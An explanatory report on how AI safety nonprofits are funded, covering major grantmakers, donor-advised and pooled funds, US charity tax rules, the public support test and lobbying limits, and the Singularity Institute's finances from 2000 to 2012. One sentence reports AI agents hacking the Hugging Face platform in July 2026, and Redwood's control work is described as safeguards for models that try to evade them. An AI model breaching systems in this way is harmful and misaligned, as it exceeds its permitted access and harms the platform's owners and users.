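# How nonprofit AI safety organisations are funded, and the arguments they make to donors

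## What AI safety nonprofits do and who pays for them

AI safety nonprofits try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing grave harm. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first decade, the field was little more than that institute and a few academics. By late 2026, the field had well over a thousand workers, and one grantmaker expected to commit more than $1 billion to it within the year. Most of the field's money still comes from donors.

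Most AI safety nonprofits worry mainly about loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue aims that nobody intended and nobody can correct. Many also work on misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons, and on the power that AI could give to a small group. Many donors see all three as sources of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

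### The kinds of organisation

Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or to contain them when they don't. Redwood Research is known for "AI control", which means designing safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). FAR.AI won more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

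Policy organisations study what governments and companies should do about AI, and some press legislators to adopt their recommendations. The Centre for the Governance of AI, founded in 2018, is among the larger research organisations. Forethought, a smaller one, has studied how a few people might use AI to seize control of a state.

Evaluation groups measure what AI systems can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Epoch AI builds benchmarks and publishes data on the AI industry's growth.

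Training programmes supply the other groups with staff. MATS is the largest research fellowship in the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in an appeal for its 2026 programmes that it takes 100 fellows twice a year and that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact runs courses and, since 2026, has made many small grants to people entering the field.

Campaigning groups address politicians and the public. ControlAI drafts bills, produces videos and briefs lawmakers, according to its *About Us* page. It wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests in more than 15 countries. Public First Action is more involved in elections and has ties to three political action committees. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says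 it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Organisations move between these groups. MIRI spent roughly its first 22 years on technical research, then turned to warning the public and drafting international agreements. It explained the change to donors in its first fundraiser for six years (MIRI, 2025).

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the best available head count. It estimated that 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 400 in total in 2022. These figures are rough and include people outside nonprofits, among them teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator. A reader from a university centre on the list objected that the count missed many academics and Chinese groups, and said the centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

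### Why they depend on gifts

Most of these organisations have little to sell. If METR warns that a new model is dangerous, the warning is useful to everyone who might be harmed, whether or not they paid for it. Economists call this a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and there is no practical way to exclude people who don't pay. Each beneficiary therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay. Governments usually step in, but Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, told Smith that philanthropy can pay for the expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Berger added that work like Redwood's clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

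AI companies are the obvious customers for these nonprofits, but a body that judges those companies loses credibility if it depends on their fees. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. The Singularity Institute had a different reason for not selling its work. Its staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that publishing generally useful AI discoveries might hasten the systems they feared. Karnofsky (2011) was sceptical and suggested that they could prove their ability by selling harmless products such as translation software.

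Some of these organisations earn part of their income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants as well as paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government, at prices meant to match industry consultants' rates. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and support from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit conference brought in slightly more than it cost. MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller, but MIRI still spent far more on producing and promoting it than it received.

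An organisation without such earnings can run out of money quickly. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for safety legislation. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its usual donors had declined to continue funding it and that it would have to close unless it received new money within 30 days.

### How a dollar gets from donor to organisation

The most direct way to fund a nonprofit is to give it money, though the gift often goes through an intermediary. Donors to METR normally use Every.org, a donation platform. After transaction fees are deducted, Every.org combines their gifts and passes the total to METR as an unrestricted grant, which METR can spend as it chooses, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Direct gifts matter most to groups that other funders avoid. Gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction allowed the founder of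 PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, to leave an earlier job, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

Far more money goes through large grantmakers, which employ staff to choose recipients. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. One of its staff investigates an organisation and recommends a sum, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that two grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI in this way. Epoch AI records $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of that total. Each employee has a lot of influence over where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on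 grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient, said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

In a pooled fund, many donors combine their money and a manager or panel decides how to divide it. At the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, the fund's head, Lowe Lundin, and two part-time advisers consider applications, and a typical grant is between $10,000 and $150,000. Pooled funds can also give to one another. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its last money into Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises several funders at once. These details come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's funders. Manifund itself offers a variant called regranting, in which chosen individuals receive a budget and decide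 for themselves which grants to make.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money or shares into it, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants from it later, perhaps years later. The charity legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's recommendations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported Epoch AI with $600,000 from such an account in January 2025.

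Tallinn is also the long-standing backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Epoch AI two grants in 2026, and Moskovitz joined him in funding the fund's main round that year. Three named supporters may therefore trace back to two fortunes, so the length of an organisation's list of supporters is a poor guide to how many independent sources of money it has.

### The reasoning behind the appeals

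Much of the field's money comes from people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good per unit of money or time. Berger told Smith that the label now has "a lot of baggage" but that the movement's aim is still close to the core of Coefficient's work.

Its followers often compare uncertain projects by expected value. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

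EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 100 lives, the same as a project certain to save 100. Berger gives this kind of reason for the early interest in AI, saying that the probability seemed low but the possible outcome was so large that it deserved attention anyway. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, because nobody can work out the chance that a research grant averts a catastrophe by counting how often similar grants have done so.

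Expected value also has to be calculated for a marginal donation, meaning what the next dollar adds to what the organisation would have done anyway, rather than for the organisation's whole record. Kidd told prospective donors that Coefficient already funded MATS well, and that more money would pay for a third fellowship in autumn 2026, 20 more places in each of the existing two, and a residency of one to two years. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* shows that the third fellowship went ahead, but small donors may not have made the difference, since a large funder might have paid for it anyway.

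An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could use well, on top of what it already expects to receive. By its own account, the Singularity Institute had almost none in 2011, when its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for additional money. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) put Forethought's at $3.9 million, the amount it sought for expansion beyond a baseline budget that it could already cover until mid-December 2026. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour claimed in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing a worldwide ban within a few years.

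Fundraising targets depend on what an organisation counts as a need. At the end of 2025, MIRI expected to hold $10 million and to spend about $8 million the following year. It wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it set a target of $6 million. It could have paid for its planned 2026 work without any donations. The appeal was for security and some growth. These may well be worth funding, but a donor should value them differently from a programme that would not happen without the money. The drive raised just over $1.8 million and secured a further grant that matched the first $1.6 million of donations.

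### The size of the field, and its neighbours

In February 2011 the Singularity Institute was spending around $500,000 a year. In August 2026 alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and the training and support of people in the field, and it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year. The figure of over $1 billion for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers all its causes, including global health and farm animals. The 13 funders in Manifund's table are expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026. That sum overstates the amount of new money, because some grants are counted twice when one funder gives to another, and several entries are guesses. Annual commitments also exceed annual spending, since many of the largest grants cover two or three years.

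Other foundations spend heavily on AI with different aims. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first grants from the initiative's pooled fund. They included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on labour, climate and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with affected communities.

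The division is older than Humanity AI. According to a Chronicle of Philanthropy survey carried by ABC News in 2023, Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller were paying for research on harms such as racial bias in facial recognition, while Open Philanthropy provided most of the support for the Center for AI Safety, which had warned of extinction. The two sets of funders also reason differently. Humanity AI's backers appeal to rights, harms already visible and the public's claim to a say over the technology, none of which requires estimating the odds of catastrophe. When asked why Coefficient does not put more money into American democracy, Berger answered that the cause is less neglected than others, which is an argument about where an additional dollar does the most good. The two sets overlap somewhat, since the Packard Foundation is both a founding partner of Humanity AI and a supporter of METR.

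### The periods in outline

- 2000 to 2012: the Singularity Institute lived on gifts from individuals, a few of them wealthy, and on a little income from its conference.
- 2013 to 2021: the Institute became MIRI, and Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought organised grantmaking to a growing field.
- 2022 to 2024: the FTX Future Fund opened and then collapsed within a year along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, while new organisations such as METR started up and public concern about AI grew.
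- 2025 to 2026: Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving and greatly enlarged its AI grants, the OpenAI Foundation prepared to become a major funder, and nonprofits began to plan for donations from people made rich by AI companies.

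## Charity status, stated missions and what tax law requires

Most American AI safety nonprofits have 501(c)(3) status under the US tax code or operate under another organisation that has it. An organisation with this status pays no income tax on the money it raises for its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must keep to a charitable purpose, publish its accounts, stay out of elections and limit its lobbying. To count as a public charity, it must usually also show that it doesn't depend on one or two donors.

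### What the status covers and what it is worth

ICNL's *US Code Section 501c3* reproduces the tax code's requirement that a charity be "organized and operated exclusively" for certain purposes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lists these as charitable, religious, educational, scientific and literary purposes, testing for public safety, fostering amateur sports competition, and preventing cruelty to children or animals. "Charitable" has a broad legal meaning that includes relief of the poor, the advancement of science and the defence of civil rights. An AI safety laboratory can qualify as scientific and a training course as educational. Qualification does not depend on whether a plan is likely to work, so charity status is not evidence that an organisation is effective.

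The deduction is worth more to people who pay higher rates of tax. A donor who pays 24% on the top part of their income and can deduct all of a $1,000 gift saves $240 in tax, so the gift costs them $760. The same donor could give about $1,316 at a net cost of $1,000. A donor who owes no US tax gains nothing from the deduction.

Charities must also file a public yearly return, the Form 990, though those with less than $50,000 in revenue send only a short electronic notice. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's returns back to 2001. They show that in 2024 MIRI took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million, and that its highest-paid employee, the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, earned $599,970. The figures arrive late; MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended.

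The public version mostly omits donors' names. Some charities publish them anyway. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, for example, lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, but three of the entries are anonymous cryptocurrency investors, so even a fairly open charity may not reveal who its main backers are.

The law divides 501(c)(3) bodies into public charities and private foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that public charities draw on a range of funding sources, while most private foundations rely on one or a few. The typical private foundation is a rich family's grantmaking body, but a research group with a single backer can become one too. It would then face excise taxes that public charities don't pay, and its donors would have lower limits on their deductions. *The Public Support Test*, a guide by the accountancy firm Kreischer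 Miller, adds that donors and grantmakers tend to view public charities more favourably.

### How the Singularity Institute's purpose changed

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that it had become a 501(c)(3) public charity and could now take deductible donations by cheque or PayPal. That month the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, published a fuller notice on its website, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. According to the notice, the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It would design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond human level.

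In the same notice, the Institute invited the public to make tax-deductible gifts and said the money would go towards building a superhuman machine. It also planned to analyse "Friendly AI", its term for AI with benevolent goals, and to promote the idea to other AI projects, but building came first. As part of that work, it began developing Flare, a programming language meant for AI development, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003.

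Its later statements of purpose put less emphasis on building AI. The wording below is from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on the Institute's tax returns.

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
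| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community around it, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

The 2007 wording still describes an organisation that makes an AI, but with more stress on safety. By 2010 the Institute proposed to develop the theory of such a system and support other people's research, and the text mentioned human survival for the first time. The Institute could fulfil its 2013 purpose even if somebody else built the AI. That purpose listed four kinds of work: research, raising awareness, advising people around the world and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals".

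The Singularity Institute changed what it told donors before it changed its tax returns. In material from 2011, it called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but the official purpose on its return that year still began with the development of self-improving AI. A donor who read only the return would have pictured something closer to an AI laboratory than a risk-reduction charity.

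The clause about building an AI still appears in MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, although MIRI had changed its strategy and dropped that plan. The return divides about $5.0 million of programme spending between public outreach and research for AI governance, and describes no work on building an AI. MIRI did revise its *Transparency and Financials* page. In November 2024 the page still said that it was imperative to work towards a theory of highly reliable AI agents. By August 2026 MIRI had removed that sentence and kept only the aim that such systems should have a positive impact.

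A purpose this broad lets a charity change strategy without rewriting its legal aims, but gives donors little protection against such changes. A donor who wants to fund a particular kind of work would learn more from the programmes described in the charity's annual return than from its stated purpose, or could attach a condition to the gift.

### The public support test

A public charity of this kind has to go on showing that its support is broad. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) set out the calculation:

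1. Add up the charity's support over five years, meaning the current tax year and the four before it. Gifts, grants and investment income count. Fees for work that serves the charity's purpose do not.
2. Count each donor's gifts only up to 2% of that total. Spouses, certain other relatives and companies under the donor's control count as the same donor.
3. Count in full any grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities.
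4. Divide the amount counted by total support.

A charity passes if the result is at least one-third. It then keeps its status for that year and the next, so it can fail the test one year without losing that status.

The 2% cap largely determines how much of a charity's support counts as public. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) gives the example of a charity with total support of $100,000, where only the first $2,000 of any one person's giving counts. Now suppose that a charity with no other income has received $1,000,000 in donations over the five years, with $700,000 from one donor and $300,000 from many small donors, none of whom exceeds the cap.

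| | At first | After $20,000 more in small gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Small gifts | $300,000 | $320,000 |
| Large donor's gifts | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Total support | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Part of the large donor's gifts that counts | $20,000 | $20,400 |
| Public support | $320,000 | $340,400 |
| Public support as a share of the total | 32.0% | 33.4% |

The charity at first fails by a little over one percentage point. It passes after raising another $20,000 from small donors, which is 2% of what it had already raised.

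When a charity has one large donor, its public share equals the small donors' share of the total plus two percentage points. To pass, the charity must therefore get at least 31.3% of its total from small gifts, which means it can accept up to $2.19 from the large donor for every dollar small donors give.

The Singularity Institute told its supporters that gifts below the 2% line counted entirely as public support and allowed it to accept more from its major donors. It added that it was running short of public support at the time, so small donations mattered. The appeal referred to the four-year period used under the older rule. The IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011) describes the change to five years.

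The Institute got the arithmetic right but overstated the law when it told readers that charities were prohibited from getting too much support from big donors. A charity may accept any amount from a donor. If it fails the public support test for long enough, it becomes a private foundation, which is a burden but doesn't require it to close or return the money.

A charity with a public share between 10% and one-third can still keep its status if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported in character. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives the example of a charity at 15%. Such a charity must explain on its return why it qualifies, for instance by showing that it continually seeks money from the public or that its board represents broad public interests. The charity in the worked case, at 32%, would have a good chance of keeping its status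 this way. A charity with one large donor can reach the 10% line with small gifts of only 8% of the total, or one dollar for every $11.50 from the large donor.

Other features of the test make small donors less necessary than the Institute's appeal implied. A charity funded equally by seventeen unrelated donors would pass without any small gifts, because 2% would count from each, for a public share of 34%. Grants from other public charities are exempt from the cap, and a grant from a donor-advised fund can be too, even when one wealthy person recommended it. New charities don't have to pass the test in their first five years, which gives a young organisation with one big backer time to find others.

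A charity can also leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation. These are large, unexpected gifts that would otherwise endanger its status, from people who have no close tie to the charity and gave because it was publicly supported. MIRI seems to have used this rule. ProPublica lists contributions of $25.8 million in 2021, a year of large cryptocurrency gifts, but MIRI included only $5.3 million for that year when it calculated its public support in 2024. That gave it a public share of 66.13%, about twice what it needed. If MIRI had counted the other $20.5 million, and that money had come from one or two people, the share would have been near one-third.

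MIRI's public support was 66%, so it did not need small gifts to make room for large ones. Small gifts have that added benefit only if a charity's percentage is close to one-third and a regular large backer is willing to give more. Donors persuaded by the argument can check the percentage in Schedule A of the charity's Form 990.

Organisations that earn much of their income can use another test. According to an IRS summary, more than one-third of their support must come from public gifts and fees related to the charity's purpose, and no more than one-third from investments and unrelated business. This test may suit a research group that sells some of its work or runs a large conference.

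### Lobbying limits and separate political bodies

The law forbids 501(c)(3) charities to support or oppose candidates for public office, and a charity that does so can lose its tax-exempt status. Charities may lobby (try to influence legislation), but lobbying can't be a substantial part of what they do. Because "substantial" is vague, many choose to be judged by a spending limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code.

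MIRI has done so, and its return shows how the limit works. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its exempt purposes may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. MIRI's spending of about $6.51 million gave it a limit of

$225,000 + 0.05 × ($6,508,698 − $1,500,000) = $475,435.

It used $56,933 of this, or 12%. Much of its advocacy falls outside the legal definition of lobbying, so the figure may look low for an organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Urging a senator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, but telling the public that AI could cause human extinction is generally education.

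The lobbying allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity can spend at most a quarter of its allowance on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A research institute can work within these limits, but a national campaign would soon exceed them.

Campaigners therefore often use a section 501(c)(4) organisation instead. It can lobby without limit for its social welfare purpose, and it can take part in elections so long as this is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct gifts to it. Some charities set up an affiliated 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4), campaigned in 2025 against proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The largest example of 2026 is Public First Action, with $80 million. A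 charity under the 501(h) limit could have spent at most $1 million a year on lobbying, and no charity could have supported candidates.

Because gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, the donor in the earlier example can give $1,316 to a charity at a net cost of $1,000, but only $1,000 to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost. The 501(c)(4) would have to do about 32% more good with each dollar to be the better choice. Some people in the field believe that it can, because 501(c)(4) work is much shorter of money than charitable work on AI safety. Such a shortage is plausible, because many donors want the deduction and private foundations are not allowed to earmark grants for lobbying. But a shortage of money doesn't show that the work succeeds. The better test is whether a particular campaign has a realistic chance of changing a law, though donors will find this harder to judge than the difference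 in tax.

### Working under another charity's status

A new project that lacks charity status, or doesn't want the paperwork, can use a fiscal sponsor. This is an existing charity that receives gifts for the project, takes legal responsibility for how the project spends them and usually keeps a percentage as a fee. Donors get a tax deduction because they are legally giving to the sponsor.

Such an arrangement especially helps projects receive money from larger donors. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software entrepreneur who gives through a donor-advised fund, explains that such funds can pay only registered nonprofits, and that he needs an organisation's tax number before he can donate. He was writing about technology nonprofits in general, and complained that many of them accept small card payments easily but make it hard to work out how to send a large gift. A donor who gives this way cannot fund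 an AI safety project directly if the project has no legal existence.

Several well-known groups began as projects of other charities. Epoch AI was sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, before it became independent. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center. This arrangement lets a group start work quickly, and funders can see what it achieves before anyone sets up a permanent organisation. But the sponsor has the final say over the money, and problems at the sponsor can harm a project even if they are unrelated to its work.

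### Charities outside the United States

Tax relief on donations generally doesn't extend to foreign charities. A Canadian or German taxpayer who gives directly to an American charity will often get no relief, so organisations with supporters in several countries have reason to set up local bodies. The Singularity Institute formed a Canadian branch in 2004, when it was still very small.

In Britain, part of the tax relief goes to the charity. When a taxpayer gives £100 under the Gift Aid scheme, the charity claims another £25 from the government, and donors who pay a higher rate of tax can claim further relief themselves. Effective Ventures Foundation, an English charity, was for years the legal home of several effective altruist projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Long-Term Future Fund. Sharing a sponsor in this way carries risk. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX,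 whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, then opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, which later decided to turn its projects into separate organisations.

German donors can deduct gifts to Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that passes the money to organisations in Germany and abroad, including some that work on existential risks. The foreign recipients therefore do not each need to set up a German charity.

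American foundations and donor-advised funds must also make extra checks before they pay a foreign organisation, and they can't make unrestricted grants to some legitimate foreign charities at all. Intermediaries can handle the checks for a fee. One intermediary quoted a fee of 2% to 4%, with a minimum fee of $250 and a minimum gift of $1,000, in a discussion of how British donors might get tax relief on gifts to an American AI safety group. A donor who gave the minimum would lose a quarter of it to the fee, as much as Gift Aid would have added.

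## How the Singularity Institute financed itself, 2000 to 2012

Even before the Singularity Institute existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it to depend on a few large donors. For its first twelve years it did.

### The plan for raising money

On 1 January 2000, nearly seven months before the institute was founded, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a nonprofit that would build a self-improving AI by 2010. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity.

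Yudkowsky considered venture capital and rejected it. He argued that a start-up would take too long to reach the real project and had a 90% chance of failing. Investors would also probably insist on owning the software, and he wanted to publish the code. He thought that one paid developer with a thousand volunteers would achieve more than ten paid developers working in private. A charity could apply to foundations, which rarely give to anything else, and offer donors a tax deduction.

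Yudkowsky expected almost all the money in the early and middle years to come from foundations and wealthy individuals, most of them in Silicon Valley. Foundations usually pay for a particular project that fits their purposes. Individuals are more willing to let a charity spend their money wherever it is most useful, but they are harder to find because they don't publish criteria or invite applications. Yudkowsky thought a version of the project that taught children mathematics would appeal to more foundations, but kept this as a last resort because it would divert the research. His main strategy was to find at least one donor so wealthy that the Institute could stop worrying about money.

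Small donors were a minor part of the plan. Yudkowsky wrote, without giving a source, that even institutions that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. He still wanted to make small gifts easy, and suggested telling donors what their money had bought, such as a computer for one of the programmers. He saw no point in paid memberships.

The plan also estimated what the Institute could do at different sizes.

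| Stage | Approximate funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | The legal work needed to accept gifts and apply for grants |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | One or two software projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, conferences and an office |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Rapid AI development, research in cognitive science and large publicity campaigns |

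Yudkowsky warned that these guesses might not even be the right order of magnitude. He thought the first stage of real work could begin with about $100,000, provided $300,000 was available to keep the project going for three years. As a check, he used the Foresight Institute's 1997 spending of $404,000.

He also wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and everyone's salary, because he thought people would trust it more and give more if they could see its finances. He worried about who would sit on the board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the directors were funders who had liked the idea of superhuman AI, then lost their nerve or began meddling with the design when it was nearly ready.

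### Founders' money and research grants

The Institute started in July 2000 with money from two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, so it did not have to begin as an empty legal shell in search of a grant, a possibility the plan had allowed for. By September, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a small private team might be able to build the AI, so he dropped the plans for published code and a thousand volunteers, though his expectations about donors lasted longer.

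The fullest account of the following years is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). Reinhart had no connection with the Institute and had never given to it, but he had pledged to pay for somebody to attend one of its courses on rational thinking and wanted to know whether he should give more. He copied the figures from its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 into a spreadsheet. He had no data for 2000 or 2001, so his account doesn't show how much the Atkinses gave to launch the Institute.

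The Institute was very small in this period. It filed the short version of the tax return for 2002 to 2004, and had about $32,450 at the end of 2004. Until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research instead of a salary. The returns stated that no public funds paid for these grants, because he was also an officer of the charity. Reinhart does not identify where the money came from, but the other founders are the most likely source.

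### Large gifts from 2006

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of that year, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had agreed to match other people's donations. He joined the Institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

Donations rose markedly in 2006 and kept growing, which Reinhart attributes to new large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These gifts, $323,000 in total, made up most of the Institute's donations that year. Thiel was the best-known backer, but he gave 39% of that total, so the Institute did not yet depend on him alone. 2008 was the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which the Institute spent more than it received. Reinhart thought it was using up a surplus from 2007.

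The Institute put its main officers on salaries in 2006, and their total pay jumped. It then fell for several years while donations grew, which Reinhart took as evidence of careful management. Officers' pay rose again from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011, according to figures collected by ProPublica.

Reinhart advised the Institute to move somewhere cheaper, since its researchers would have to accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Readers debated this in the comments on Reinhart's earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). One critic complained that Yudkowsky asked others to make sacrifices while living in one of the world's most expensive regions. The critic thought donors such as Thiel would keep giving wherever the Institute was. Another reader replied that wealthy donors like to meet the people they support. That reader had objected when the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity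 behind Wikipedia, moved from Florida to San Francisco, but within a year or two the foundation was receiving gifts of several million dollars.

The Institute's history fits the second view better. It found its first very rich outside backer, Thiel, within a year of moving to the Bay Area, as Yudkowsky had hoped. Thiel might have heard of it anyway, but if the move helped win him over, it was probably worth the higher rents.

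### The Singularity Summit

The Institute's only substantial earnings came from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other emerging technologies. The Institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology. The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University.

The Institute charged for the Summit in 2007, although Reinhart wrote that it stayed free until 2008. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, advertised tickets at $50. The tax returns support this date, since they first show Summit income in 2007. Emerson explained that similar events normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the Institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, so covering it from $50 tickets alone would have taken about 2,032 paying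 visitors.

The Summit cost more each year, but ticket sales and sponsorship kept pace, and by 2010 it was making a surplus. ProPublica lists the Institute's programme income for 2010, which then came entirely from the Summit, as $158,891. That income rose to $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012, although some of this may have come from other events, such as a rationality course in the summer of 2011.

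These sums are income before costs. In 2011 programme income was 30% of everything the Institute received, but most of it probably went on running the events, leaving little for research. Reinhart valued the Summit as publicity, paid for by ticket buyers and sponsors, that introduced people to the Institute's ideas and might turn some of them into donors. He did not account for staff time. Amy Willey Labenz, who became the Institute's chief operating officer in 2010, was also the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012.

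In December 2012 Singularity University, an educational organisation in Silicon Valley, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The Institute reported $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after reporting none in 2010 or 2011. Much of this may have come from selling the conference, but ProPublica's summary of the returns does not name the assets. Programme income fell to $1,203 in 2013, but the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, could manage without it because donations rose to $1.33 million and spending fell by nearly half, to about $702,000.

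### The theft of 2009

Labenz joined the Institute as an intern in September 2009. In November she noticed discrepancies in the accounts that others had missed, and discovered that a contractor had been embezzling money. An early police report put the loss at $51,000, while the Institute's tax return for the year put it at $118,803.

This was a serious loss for such a small organisation. The Institute told Karnofsky that its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, so the contractor had taken the equivalent of 19% of a year's income. The Institute began 2010 with net assets of about $169,600, calculated from that year's return, and would have had about $288,400 without the theft.

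Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, wrote in a December 2009 email that the staff had trusted the contractor, who had abused that trust, and that legal action limited what he could disclose. The Institute pressed criminal charges instead of bringing a civil suit, partly to deter others. It eventually recovered some of the money.

The Institute also changed how it monitored its accounts. Labenz became chief compliance officer before the end of the year. According to a reply in the discussion of Reinhart's examination, board members gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. These are ordinary precautions that the Institute could have taken earlier at almost no cost.

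Most of the board had also changed by spring 2011. Recent major donors held three of the five seats, a majority of the kind Yudkowsky had feared in 2000, and he and Vassar held the other two. The danger he had described was remote because no superhuman AI was close to completion, and people who had given large sums had good reason to check where the money went.

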